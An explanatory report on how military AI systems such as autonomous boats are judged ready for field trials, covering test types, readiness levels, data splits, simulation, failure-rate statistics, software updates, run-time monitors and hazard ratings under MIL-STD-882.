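# Field trials of military AI systems before deployment: how readiness is judged and how schedule pressure affects it

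## What a field trial is and who decides that a system may enter one

A field trial of a military AI system is any use of the system outdoors, on a range, at sea or with troops, to learn how it performs before it goes into service. The system may steer a boat, pick out targets in a video feed, coordinate a swarm of drones or aim fire at incoming weapons. Armed forces held sea trials and firing trials long before they had computers, and much of today's procedure comes from those trials. That procedure suits AI badly because engineers can change the software overnight and nobody can list in advance all the situations it will encounter.

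Several officials and offices share the decision to let a military AI system enter a field trial. In the United States, which has the fullest public record, they are the programme manager, a safety office, the range operator and sometimes a senior test official. Whose approval is needed depends largely on the kind of trial.

### A boat's way to the open sea

An uncrewed boat crossing busy water must avoid rocks and buoys and obey the international collision regulations, which set out which of two vessels gives way and which holds its course. Leidos, an American defence contractor, developed software for such a boat under a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By late 2014 the company had completed about 26,000 simulation runs, according to Unmanned Systems Technology (2014). Shephard Media's *Leidos runs at-sea testing for autonomous vessel prototype* describes how it also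 installed the software and sensors on a stand-in, a 32-foot work boat. A second vessel deliberately met the work boat, crossed its path and overtook it. The sea testing took 42 days, and on one outing the boat passed through narrow channels and kept clear of ships that were not part of the planned tests. Both outlets use nearly the same wording, so their judgement that the testing succeeded is probably the company's own. The full-size ship, the 130-foot Sea Hunter, came later. Land Mobile's *US self-piloting ship christened by DARPA* reported that its christening marked the move from design and construction to open-water testing, which DARPA ran jointly with the Office of Naval Research.

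A newer DARPA ship, the 180-foot USX-1 Defiant, has no room for people. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* (2025) is a running log of its progress. In March 2025 the team tested the ship's component systems, and how they worked together, in Puget Sound, a sheltered inlet in Washington State. The ship reached the Pacific on 4 September and sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles to Port Hueneme in California in five days. There the team practised refuelling at sea, using water instead of fuel. Engineers altered the ship over the winter, and by late March 2026 it was in acceptance trials for changes to its navigation and machinery software.

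Each step makes the test more realistic and gives the testers less control. A simulator contains only the weather and ships that its programmers thought of. Trials in sheltered water add real radar echoes, currents and faults such as loose connectors, with a safety boat close by. Trials on the open sea add skippers who do not know the test plan.

### Five kinds of trial

A single day at sea can be an experiment, a demonstration, a developmental test or an operational test, depending on what the people ashore want to learn from it.

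Testers run an experiment to learn something they do not know, such as how an autonomous boat responds when spray covers a camera or two ships converge on it at once. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes experimentation as discovery, as opposed to certification, and allows the criteria for success to change during the experiment. An experiment can be worthwhile even if the boat makes mistakes, as long as the testers learn from them.

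People hold a demonstration mainly to show leaders, buyers or the public what a system can do. In December 2020, for example, an AI algorithm controlled the sensors and navigation systems of a U.S. Air Force U-2 spy plane while the pilot flew it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists this flight among the demonstrations that the Air Force used to make the case for AI and to learn what fitting it into aircraft would involve. A demonstration shows whether a system can do something at all, usually under conditions that the organisers picked. Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, favour experiments over demonstrations in *The Value of Experimentation, Not Demonstration*, their follow-up to a 2024 meeting on the Pentagon's joint experiments.

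Official American usage makes the word "demonstration" ambiguous. Programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route for prototypes and quick fielding, have to pass an "operational demonstration". The rules, reproduced in the Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, call for representative units, whole missions from planning to debrief, and as little help from the contractor as possible. An operational test agency, independent of the programme, plans and runs the event. This is much closer to an operational test than to a display for visitors, so a reader who sees "successfully demonstrated" in a press release needs to check which kind of event took place.

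The developer or the programme office uses a developmental test to find faults and check that the design meets its specification. An operational test puts the system in the hands of typical users in realistic conditions to check whether they can do their job with it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the same study, explains that Air Force aircraft have traditionally gone through the two strictly in that order (DAF is the Department of the Air Force). A system that fails the developmental test goes back to the designers, and one that fails the operational test goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes the operational test may go to the forces. It reaches "initial operating capability" once an ordinary unit can use it effectively, and full capability often years later.

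The study committee concluded that this division had worked for some 70 years but fails for AI, because a deployed model needs continual retraining and therefore continual testing. The Pentagon's guidebook likewise favours a "continuum" in which developers, government testers and users share events and data. The argument is sound for software, but the approach has a drawback, which the Department of Defense partly concedes when it describes a conflict between the speed and quality of testing. When a single voyage serves as an experiment, a developmental test and a showpiece, it is harder to tell afterwards what the results establish.

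Finally, some systems are used in combat before their testing is finished. Combat shows whether a system works against people who are doing their best to defeat it. Peacetime testers can only imitate such opponents with mock adversaries, and the guidebook warns that testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. But combat is a poor setting for a test because nobody controls the conditions, records are patchy, and a failure can injure or kill soldiers or bystanders.

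### The systems, and how autonomous they are

How much of this sequence a system needs depends on what the AI does. Testers can try a target-recognition program on recorded images for months before testing it outdoors. The National Academies committee calls such a program an "element", meaning a component with one narrow skill. It notes that elements also differ from one another, since a route planner is well suited to proof, while a neural network that detects targets has quite different weaknesses. Navigation autonomy for a vessel combines several elements with an engine and a rudder, so testers have to try it on the water.

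A trial of a swarm must also test how the machines interact. The U.S. Navy has described a demonstration in which several uncrewed boats patrolled open water, divided the tasks among themselves and classified other vessels from camera images. Counter-drone weapons may leave an operator too few seconds to exercise judgement, so a human who is formally in charge may in practice just trust the machine, or refuse to. The Pentagon's guidebook makes this point about missile defence, but it applies to counter-drone weapons too.

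Many products sold as autonomous are partly remote-controlled. Specialists speak of a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, "on the loop", who watches and can step in, or "out of the loop". One system may use all three arrangements on a single trip. Sea Hunter normally runs with sparse remote supervision, but an operator can also pilot it remotely. Lopez (2021), in *Department of Defense's Autonomous Vessel Tests Proceed*, reported that another Pentagon test ship had covered more than 4,700 nautical miles "almost entirely autonomously". A reader would need to know when people took over, because if they did so in harbour mouths and heavy traffic, the remaining miles were the easy ones. The handover also needs testing, since a remote operator may have only moments to understand a situation that the software could not handle.

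### Who takes part and what they want

The developer wants test time on the water because faults are cheaper to fix now than once the system is in service. It also wants the system to perform well, because its next contract may depend on the result. These aims conflict, since a test designed to find faults produces unimpressive footage.

The programme office, the government team that manages the purchase, is responsible for cost, schedule and performance, but it cannot set the terms of testing alone. Under a 2019 Army directive on middle-tier programmes, the Army's development organisation, the test organisation and the users' representative must all approve the test strategy, through officials of matching rank. The directive also lets decision makers accept risk to deliver sooner.

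The range operator, which also serves other customers, controls the water or land for the day. It must keep the trial inside its boundary and away from other traffic, but it isn't responsible for judging how well the boat performs. The safety authority has a similarly narrow interest, which makes its approval valuable. According to the Defense Acquisition University, the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command must complete a safety release before soldiers do any hands-on testing, use or maintenance of a system. This approval matters more for an autonomous boat because there is no helmsman to act as the last safeguard, so responsibility for safety moves to the people who designed and tested the boat.

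Military users want something better than what they have, and the National Academies committee expects them to compare an AI system with the way they did the job before. They also want to see a system early. For example, sailors from the Navy's uncrewed-boat squadron at Port Hueneme took part in Defiant's sea trials. Independent testers want a finding that will hold up when someone with a financial stake disputes it. The most senior independent tester in the Pentagon is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). If a decision to field a system or move it to another purchasing route will rest on a middle-tier operational demonstration, the DOT&E's office must approve the demonstration plan before the demonstration starts.

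Political leaders want a capability by a certain date and something to show for the money, and they take the blame if a trial kills someone. Some of them also have a formal role in approving autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 concerns weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. For those it covers, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system before formal development. The system needs approval again before fielding, with a different under secretary replacing one of the first two. Officials much further down decide whether a particular boat may leave the quay on a given day. An unarmed self-driving boat falls outside the directive, although the guidebook recommends the directive's principles for all autonomous systems.

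### Technology readiness levels

Officials often sum up a system's maturity as a technology readiness level, a number from 1 to 9. The stages below follow the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*; the right-hand column is an illustration.

| Level | Stage | For a self-driving boat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Published work on collision avoidance by computer |
| 2 | Concept or application | A design for a ship that plans its own route |
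| 3 | Proof of concept | A route planner that solves simple cases |
| 4 | Components in the laboratory | Planner and radar tracker working on a bench |
| 5 | Laboratory-scale validation | The whole package in a detailed simulator |
| 6 | Pilot-scale prototype in a relevant environment | A small work boat at sea |
| 7 | Full-scale prototype in a relevant environment | The full-size ship at sea |
| 8 | Completed system, tested and demonstrated | The finished ship in its final tests |
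| 9 | System in operation | The ship at work in a fleet |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, advises agencies to begin product development only when a technology has reached readiness level 6, and preferably 7. It has found that the readiness of key technologies at the start affects a product's cost and schedule, so the scale has some use as a warning. But GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* says that a readiness assessment, which covers the critical technologies one by one, does not assign a level of risk to the project or predict whether the system will meet its performance goals. It also says that an assessment should be more than "a single number at single points in time".

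Those limits are serious for AI software. A readiness level records that one version worked in one setting. The guidebook allows for updates that arrive "weekly or even daily", and after each one the old result applies to a version the boat no longer runs. Engineers can recover part of the evidence with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change broke anything, but they can repeat only the situations they thought to record.

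A new environment does similar damage even when the code stays the same. GAO already says that a proven technology needs to be reassessed when it moves to a different environment. The case for reassessment is stronger with machine learning, because the software's behaviour depends on the examples it learned from. The National Academies committee calls it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. A boat that has learned to recognise ferries and yachts off Washington State may not recognise a wooden fishing boat in the Persian Gulf, but its readiness level would be 7 in both places.

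### Three meanings of "ready"

Much confusion about trials comes from using "ready" in three senses. A system may be ready to be tried, to be bought or to be used in war, and these are separate judgements based on different evidence.

A system is ready for a field trial when the people in charge have good grounds to think that they can contain whatever it does. It does not have to work well, because the purpose of the trial is to learn how it behaves. Completing the required reviews does not guarantee that those grounds exist. The Department of Defense cites a 2023 case in which a team re-examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before the flight test. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between human and software, and the findings led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

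A system is ready to be bought when it meets its contract, a factory can make it repeatedly, and it beats the alternatives at the price. Many systems that are fit to try never reach that point. Of 80 Air Force projects that included AI in April 2021, 74 were funded with research and development money and six with procurement money, according to a GAO count reprinted by the National Academies. Trade reporting tends to blur the difference between being fit to try and being ready to buy. When the U.S. Navy picked HII's ROMULUS boat for the at-sea testing phase of a programme in June 2026, it had decided only that the boat was worth testing, but *Autonomous Surface Vessel Advances to At-Sea Testing & Evaluation* (Wylie, 2026) presented the coming trials as a means "to prove its multi-domain operational readiness".

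Whether a system is ready for war depends on the mission, the enemy and what else is available. The National Academies committee says that how much testing is enough depends on urgency, the consequences of failure and users' needs, among other things, and it declines to name a fixed amount. That seems right for use in war. A navy with nothing else to send may sensibly use a boat that it would return to the builder in peacetime, but the urgency does not make that boat any safer to test beside a crewed one.

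## The evidence a system needs before it leaves the laboratory

Before an autonomous boat first goes to sea, its builders can specify what it has to do and in what conditions, test its trained models on recorded data, run the software in a simulator and then on the boat's own computers, and test the assembled boat at the quayside. Simulation covers many more situations than a test of the whole boat, but less accurately. None of these steps provides enough evidence alone, and American rules give programmes a lot of freedom to decide how much of each to do before the first outing.

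### What the Pentagon requires and what it recommends

The most detailed binding text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024 and implements its parent instruction of the same date, *DoDI 5000.98* (2024). The manual governs operational tests and "live fire" tests, which measure how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. This leaves a large gap early in a system's life, because experiments and ordinary developmental tests at sea can take place long before an operational test.

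The manual also concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The Department of Defense deferred coverage of generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until test methods for them mature. A boat that learned to steer by trial and error in a simulator would still need an operational test under the parent instruction, but the manual's AI procedures would not apply to it.

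The Pentagon mostly offers advice on developmental tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) explains how machine learning changes a tester's job. Its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers machines that act physically on their own. Neither guidebook is binding, though some of what they describe is required for other reasons. For example, the September guidebook notes that Department of Defense regulations require test teams to use scientific test design and statistical analysis.

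The manual was still in force in July 2026, when the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) showed it with no changes in its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*. As of June 2026, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed the February guidebook and no successor to it. The September guidebook's status is less certain because the log omits it, and frequent revisions were expected. That guidebook draws on the general test instruction, DoDI 5000.89, which was still in use in February 2026, because the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took its authority from it.

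### Stating the task and the operating envelope

Before testers can judge whether a boat avoids collisions well enough, someone has to write down the standard it must meet and the conditions in which it must meet it. In the September guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends that written requirements name the decisions the machine must make, the knowledge it needs for them, a way to score each one, and the conditions in which it will make them. For example, to give way to a crossing ship, the boat needs the other vessel's bearing, course and speed, and testers can score the decision by how far apart the two vessels pass. The range of conditions in which tests have shown a system to work, such as speed, weather and traffic, is called its operating envelope.

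How a boat manoeuvres matters as well as the result. It may clear a ferry by a safe distance but turn so late that the ferry's captain has already put the engines into reverse. A requirement that specified only the passing distance would count this as a success.

The Pentagon says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test. Testers notice such defects sooner than most people, which is a good reason to involve them when officials draft the requirements, as both guidebooks recommend. GAO has gone further and asked the Pentagon to write early tester involvement into its policy on how programmes plan their purchases. This was part of a set of 13 recommendations, of which the department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

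The number of possible conditions is the harder problem. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and the behaviour of friendly forces, and estimates that the combinations could easily reach billions or trillions. For example, twenty factors with three settings each, such as calm, moderate and rough water, give about 3.5 billion combinations.

Test designers cover pairs of settings instead of every combination. A couple of dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair at least once, so the boat is tested in rough water with low sun, in low sun with heavy traffic, and so on. This catches faults that one or two conditions trigger. A fault that occurs only with low sun, a following sea and a white hull together can still go undetected, and the design will leave out any factor that nobody thought to list.

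An envelope is also useful only if the software or the remote operator can tell when the boat has left it. For example, "light traffic" is a poor limit unless one of them can detect when traffic is no longer light. For operational tests, the Department of Defense requires testers to examine how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes outside its expected performance envelope.

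### Testing the model on data it has not seen

A trained model may do well on its training images because it has memorised them, so testers need images it has never encountered. The Department of Defense divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the training set and adjust its settings with the validation set. They share the test set with government testers so that both sides can score the finished model on the same examples. Only the testers hold the independent test set, which must share no examples with the other three and must include conditions unlike those in the training data.

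Keeping the test set secret matters even if the developer is honest. A team that can see its score on a set of images will keep the versions of its model that score well, and after enough rounds it will have fitted the model to those images without training on them.

An independent test set can share no examples with the training data and still closely resemble it. Two neighbouring frames of the same video are different examples, but they show nearly the same scene, so a model trained on one will do well on the other. A stricter approach is to split the data by voyage, harbour or season, so that the independent set comes from places and days that the developer never recorded.

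The choice of score can also mislead. Test strategies under the manual must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the model detects. Suppose testers show a detector 10,000 images, of which 100 contain a small boat. The detector finds 80 of the boats and raises 20 false alarms. Its precision and recall are both 80%, but its accuracy is 99.6%. A useless detector that never reported a boat would still have an accuracy of 99%, so it is hard to tell the two apart from accuracy alone.

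The Pentagon's manual requires a programme to have a data plan and to test the model as part of the whole system, but makes testing the model on its own optional. This is defensible, since soldiers use the whole system and never the model alone. But a programme that skips the standalone test will discover the model's weaknesses later, when they are harder to separate from other faults on a boat.

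Even a good score on good recorded data doesn't show the consequences of a model's mistakes, because the next image is the same whatever the model outputs. At sea, a wrong turn changes what the boat's cameras record next, and one small error can put the boat in a position that no training image shows.

### Simulation

A simulator closes that loop, because the simulated boat turns when the software commands a turn. Programmes can also run simulations faster than real time on large computers, and the Department of Defense writes of examining performance over "trillions of scenarios". Leidos ran far fewer for Sea Hunter, at 26,000.

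The September guidebook recommends using these simulator runs to decide where to test realistically. The test team first runs a very large batch to find out where the software works, where it fails, and where the boundary between the two lies. It then runs its expensive, realistic tests near that boundary, because it would learn little from a test the software is sure to pass or sure to fail. If a realistic test contradicts the simulator, the cause is usually a wrong assumption in the simulator, which the team corrects before repeating the batch.

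A companion manual, DoDM 5000.102, requires verification, validation and accreditation of simulations that support an operational evaluation. Verification checks that the simulation works as its designers intended. Validation checks that it resembles the real world closely enough for its intended use, and accreditation means that an official has accepted it for that use. The Department of Defense recommends, but does not require, that programmes use government-owned simulators and run the exact software that the real system will use. It also advises testers to check that the simulator matches the spread of live results as well as their average.

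Independent ownership of the simulator is worth the trouble because developers tend to build the same assumptions into their software and their simulator. If they assume that other ships obey the collision regulations, they will write boat software that relies on this and simulate an ocean in which every skipper complies, so the boat will pass without ever meeting a ship that breaks the rules.

Running a simulation more times reduces the uncertainty that comes from chance, but it does not reduce errors in the simulator itself. Under the Pentagon's manual, test strategies must also include simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Programmes depend most on simulation in these conditions, but its results deserve the least confidence there because testers have the fewest real measurements to check them against. There is no good way to avoid this, since staging dozens of real near-collisions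 with a tanker, for example, would be too dangerous.

### Real hardware in the loop

The next step is to run the software on the computers, memory and network that the boat will carry, while a simulator feeds it signals in real time. Engineers call this processor-in-the-loop testing, and its main purpose is to check that the software makes decisions in time. A boat at 30 knots covers about 15 metres a second. If its computer takes half a second longer than the developer's server to recognise a buoy, the boat starts to turn nearly eight metres closer to it.

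The boat's computer may also run a slightly different model than the developer's server does. Engineers often compress a model or convert it to another format to fit a smaller processor, and this can change its answers. The Department of Defense tells operational testers to consider such effects. A score from the developer's server is evidence about the boat only if somebody has checked that the altered model gives the same results.

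Remote operators can join at this stage, working at realistic consoles. Testers then learn whether people trust the software about as much as its performance justifies, and whether an operator who has watched it work well for three hours still notices when it starts to go wrong.

Bench tests that use a simulator usually miss sensor problems, because the simulator often supplies finished radar tracks or clean images in place of a real radar and camera. These tests also don't reproduce salt on a lens, a connector that works loose after six hours of vibration, or a computer that slows down as its compartment heats up.

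### The assembled system

Parts that work on their own can fail when combined. A route planner might be designed to receive a report on every nearby ship once a second, while the radar tracker sends a report only when a ship changes course. Both programs work as their designers intended, but the planner loses track of a ship on a steady course.

For this reason the manual's strictest requirements concern integrated testing. Testers must evaluate how the AI interacts with the other components and with its human operators, what happens when the system makes an error, and what unexpected behaviour occurs. They must also judge whether users can recognise odd behaviour and react before it does harm.

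Testers can first run the assembled boat's engines, rudder, radios and stop commands at the quay. The Department of Defense also describes an intermediate stage, "live, virtual, constructive" testing, in which the real boat moves through the water while its software receives radar contacts for simulated vessels and manoeuvres around them. Testers can stage a near-collision without a second real vessel, but the range still needs its usual precautions because the boat is moving.

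The September guidebook calls integration testing "necessary but not sufficient" because some behaviour appears only in complex real environments. It recommends that the test team assemble its results into an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to the evidence for it. This is useful because it exposes claims that have no evidence. But an assurance case cannot combine several kinds of partial evidence into one number, so officials at the readiness review still have to decide whether the evidence as a whole is good enough.

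### What a clean record proves

Programmes like to report that a system completed its tests without a failure. What that is worth depends on the number of runs. If the true chance of failure on each run is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one test series in twenty would have no failures. The table also covers series with one or two failures, which need a longer version of the same calculation.

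| Runs | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 22% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 75 | 0 | 3.9% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 473 | 1 | 1% |
| 628 | 2 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

Suppose a programme cuts a planned 300 test runs to 75 to save time. It can publicly report a trial without failures after either series, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3.9% after 75 clean runs, compared with 1% after 300. The shorter series is also much more likely to miss a real fault. A boat that fails on 2% of runs has a 22% chance of completing 75 runs without a failure, but only about a 0.2% chance of completing 300.

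A single failure raises the number of runs a team needs to show a failure rate below 1% from 299 to about 473. Fixing the fault, even when the fix is sound, creates a new version of the software, and the clean runs before the repair tested only the old one. The team will still be tempted to keep those runs and drop the failure from the count.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reported on a letter of 19 October 2026 about Project Agincourt, a Pentagon drive to adopt autonomous systems faster. Its two signatories wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military buys in quantity. A competition is a good way to find out which of five boats is fastest or easiest to use. But if each boat makes a dozen runs, one that succeeds every time could still have a failure rate of 22%, so competitions cannot replace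 the longer series of tests.

The formula assumes that the runs are representative of real use. Suppose one real outing in 20 involves fog, and the boat fails half the time in fog and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is 2.5%, but a team that tests only in clear weather can complete 299 clean runs and report a bound of 1%. The same assumption limits what simulation can prove. Had all 26,000 of Leidos's simulated runs been clean, the formula would have given a bound of about 0.012%, but only on the boat's failure rate in simulation.

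Finding weak spots and estimating a failure rate therefore need separate sets of runs. A team that concentrates its runs on the boundary of the envelope, as the Pentagon recommends, will see more failures than an ordinary user would. To estimate the failure rate in service, the team has to draw runs from the mix of conditions the boat will meet, or weight its results to match that mix.

### Many boats, one program

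A failure rate that seems tolerable for one boat may not be tolerable for a fleet. If each of 30 boats has an independent 1% chance of failing on an outing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. To reduce that to 1%, each boat would need a failure rate of about 0.03%, and a team would need nearly 9,000 runs without a failure to demonstrate it.

The calculation assumes that the 30 boats fail independently, which is reasonable for a blocked fuel filter or a cracked antenna. It is wrong for a software fault, because all 30 boats run the same program. Suppose the program fails whenever the sun is low over flat water, and that this happens on one outing in a hundred. The chance of any failure on a given outing is then 1%, compared with 26% for independent faults, but all 30 boats fail together. The average number of failures per outing is 0.3 in both cases, but only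 the shared fault is at all likely to send the whole fleet off course at once. With independent faults, the chance of three or more boats failing on one outing is about 0.3%.

People plan for boats to fail one at a time, when a single chase boat can deal with the runaway. In real fleets, failures will be neither fully independent nor fully shared, because the boats run the same software but sense the water from different positions. One boat's sudden stop can also cause the next boat to collide.

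Shared faults also weaken the test record. Suppose a team sends 15 boats out on each of 20 days and counts 300 runs without a failure. If the dangerous faults depend on weather or light, which all the boats share, the team has only 20 independent tests, one per day. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 14% of days, compared with about 1% of runs if all 300 were independent.

### When an update cancels old evidence

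All these results apply to one version of the software. An update invalidates earlier evidence if it could have changed the behaviour that the evidence was about. A new colour scheme on the operator's screen does not invalidate the collision tests, but a change to how often the radar tracker sends reports may, even if the collision-avoidance code is unchanged, because the planner relies on the timing of those reports.

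Retraining is the hardest case because it can alter the numbers throughout a neural network, whereas in ordinary software an engineer can often point to the lines that changed and argue that the rest is the same. A retrained model that gets better at recognising kayaks may get worse at recognising buoys. The Department of Defense also warns that training involves chance, and that the same data can produce different models. The evidence therefore applies only to the particular trained model that testers examined, even if another model was trained in the same way.

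Some systems may eventually keep learning after deployment. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids everything brown. Test results for such a system may be out of date by the end of the trial that produced them.

A team that updates its software every week would need about 43 failure-free runs a day to establish a 1% bound on each version's failure rate from scratch. No boat programme could manage that at sea. In practice, teams carry some of the old evidence over to the new version, and the dispute is about how much. The September guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with new results. The method is sound, but it needs a figure for how far the old version's record applies to the new one, and the people who supply that figure may also want the boat to sail on schedule.

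The manual requires test plans to state when and how often engineers retrain the models, including during the tests themselves, and what retesting follows. The programme manager must also set criteria in advance that will trigger new tests after the system enters service. For autonomous weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires checks that critical safety features still work after any change made since the initial operational test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require separate tests of any new operating state, such as an added patrol mode. If engineers change the rules for moving from one state to another, the whole weapon may need operational testing again.

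The same directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. An army that faces an inventive enemy needs this ability, but each reprogramming puts earlier test results in doubt. The safeguards also begin only after the initial operational test, so they do little for a prototype whose developer changes its code between one morning's trial and the next. These rules may soon change. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for faster adoption of military AI and ordered an update to a department directive, probably 3000.09.

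### Regression tests and run-time monitoring

Regression tests are the main defence against bad updates, and a good set includes every situation that once caused a failure. The manual requires testers to automate them as far as possible, which works well with simulators and recorded data. An overnight batch can show that the new version no longer handles buoys correctly.

Such a library becomes less useful if developers see its results after every change and adjust the software until it passes, because they have then fitted the model to the library's examples too. The Department of Defense partly addresses this by having testers add to the independent test set over time. A few live runs after each significant update are still worthwhile, because the automated tests miss problems that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

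Run-time assurance is meant to catch unsafe behavior that the tests missed. A separate onboard monitor watches the main software during the mission and blocks unsafe actions, for instance by stopping a boat when it gets too close to another vessel. The monitor can be much simpler than the main software, so engineers have a better chance of testing it thoroughly, and it can stay the same while the main software changes every week. The Department of Defense accepts that a validated monitor lowers the strength of evidence needed to certify the rest of the system.

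That concession is reasonable only if the monitor fails independently of the software it checks. Suppose the main software makes a dangerous error on 1% of runs and the monitor misses 10% of those errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through on 0.1% of runs. If they share a camera, and most errors happen because the camera doesn't pick up an obstacle, the monitor will miss most of the same obstacles and the rate will stay close to 1%. A monitor with its own radar would catch many more of them.

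Another kind of monitoring checks for data drift, a gradual change in what the system encounters compared with its training data. Operational testers must arrange for drift to be detected promptly, and must support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. A drift alarm shows that the system's inputs have changed, but not whether its decisions are still good, so somebody has to look at the data and decide whether to retest.

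It is not clear that programmes are set up to monitor systems after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a GAO review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage, when officials might reasonably not know yet. But monitoring depends on sensors, data links and recording equipment, which engineers find much easier to include in the original design than to add to a finished system.

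## Keeping people safe if the system misbehaves

A trial team cannot find every fault before an autonomous boat leaves the quay, so it has to plan for the possibility that the boat will do something dangerous. The team lists the hazards, rates each one for severity and likelihood, chooses controls, and records the risk that remains.

American programmes do this under the standard MIL-STD-882. Its edition E is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), and the current text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is edition E with a first set of changes. An edition F may follow. Conference slides by DeLuca (2024) report that a working group had found 62 gaps in edition E, and that the Air Force would write the new edition if the plan won approval. The Air Force (2026) still referred to edition E in safety rules it issued for a test centre that May.

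The standard binds a contractor only when the contract requires it. Even then, only the definitions and general requirements apply automatically. The more detailed tasks, including one on planning for the hazards of test events, apply only if the contract names each of them.

### Listing what could go wrong

The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage. The usual way to find hazards is to go through the boat part by part and ask what happens if the radio fails, the rudder jams or the radar goes blank. This method misses accidents in which every part works as designed.

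System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in how a system is controlled. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls what, from the test director down to the throttle. For each command, the team asks when giving it or failing to give it would be dangerous, and whether it could come too early, too late or for too long. For example, starting the engine is harmless in open water but dangerous while a diver is clearing the propeller.

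*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes how an Air Force test squadron used the method before flying an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under neural network control in July 2023. The networks had learned by trial and error, and their inputs included the aircraft's safety limits. This is probably the flight mentioned earlier, for which a second review found 50 more issues.

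### Rating each hazard

The Department of Defense sorts hazards into four levels of severity. A catastrophic hazard could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cost someone a day's work or the programme at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. Serious environmental damage also counts as catastrophic or critical, depending on whether it is reversible. The team combines the severity with one of six levels of probability:

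| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional: likely to occur at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
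| E. Improbable: may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F. Eliminated: cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

A hazard that could kill someone stays at Medium risk or above until the team eliminates it. Warnings, training and protective clothing cannot move a hazard to level F, which is only for eliminated hazards.

The probability column is the weak part of the matrix for a new system. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. Treated as a rate per outing, that would take about three million outings without a failure to prove from trials alone. Under the standard, measured rates are preferable, but a team without them may use the verbal descriptions, so a prototype's rating rests largely on judgement.

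A trial also gets its own rating, which the standard calls "event risk", for a particular configuration of hardware and software during a particular event, such as a test or demonstration. The same boat might rate Medium in an empty bay and High in a crowded harbour. Strictly, installing a new version of the software the night before a trial calls for a review of both ratings.

### Software with little human control

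The standard requires a team to rate software by how much control it has, as well as by severity and probability, because past failure rates are little help in predicting how a program written for one machine will fail. It defines five categories of control. Category 1, "autonomous", is software that controls potentially dangerous hardware with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention. Category 2, "semi-autonomous", leaves enough time for an independent safety mechanism to act. Category 3 software needs a person or another controller to complete the command, and it has redundant protection. Category 4 software only informs decisions, and category 5 software does not affect safety.

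"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech because it depends on the time available to intervene as well as on the software. A boat that steers itself a mile from anything else, with a working stop command, fits category 2. The same software belongs in category 1 when the boat is travelling at 30 knots, 30 metres from a chase boat, because it could hit the chase boat in two seconds.

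The category and the severity together decide how thoroughly the developer must examine the software. If a failure could kill someone, the developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code of both category 1 and category 2 software, and test its safety in depth. Adding a stop button does not remove this requirement. A programme may skip this work, but it must then record the software's contribution to the risk as High, and the programme manager must prepare a formal case for someone to accept that risk.

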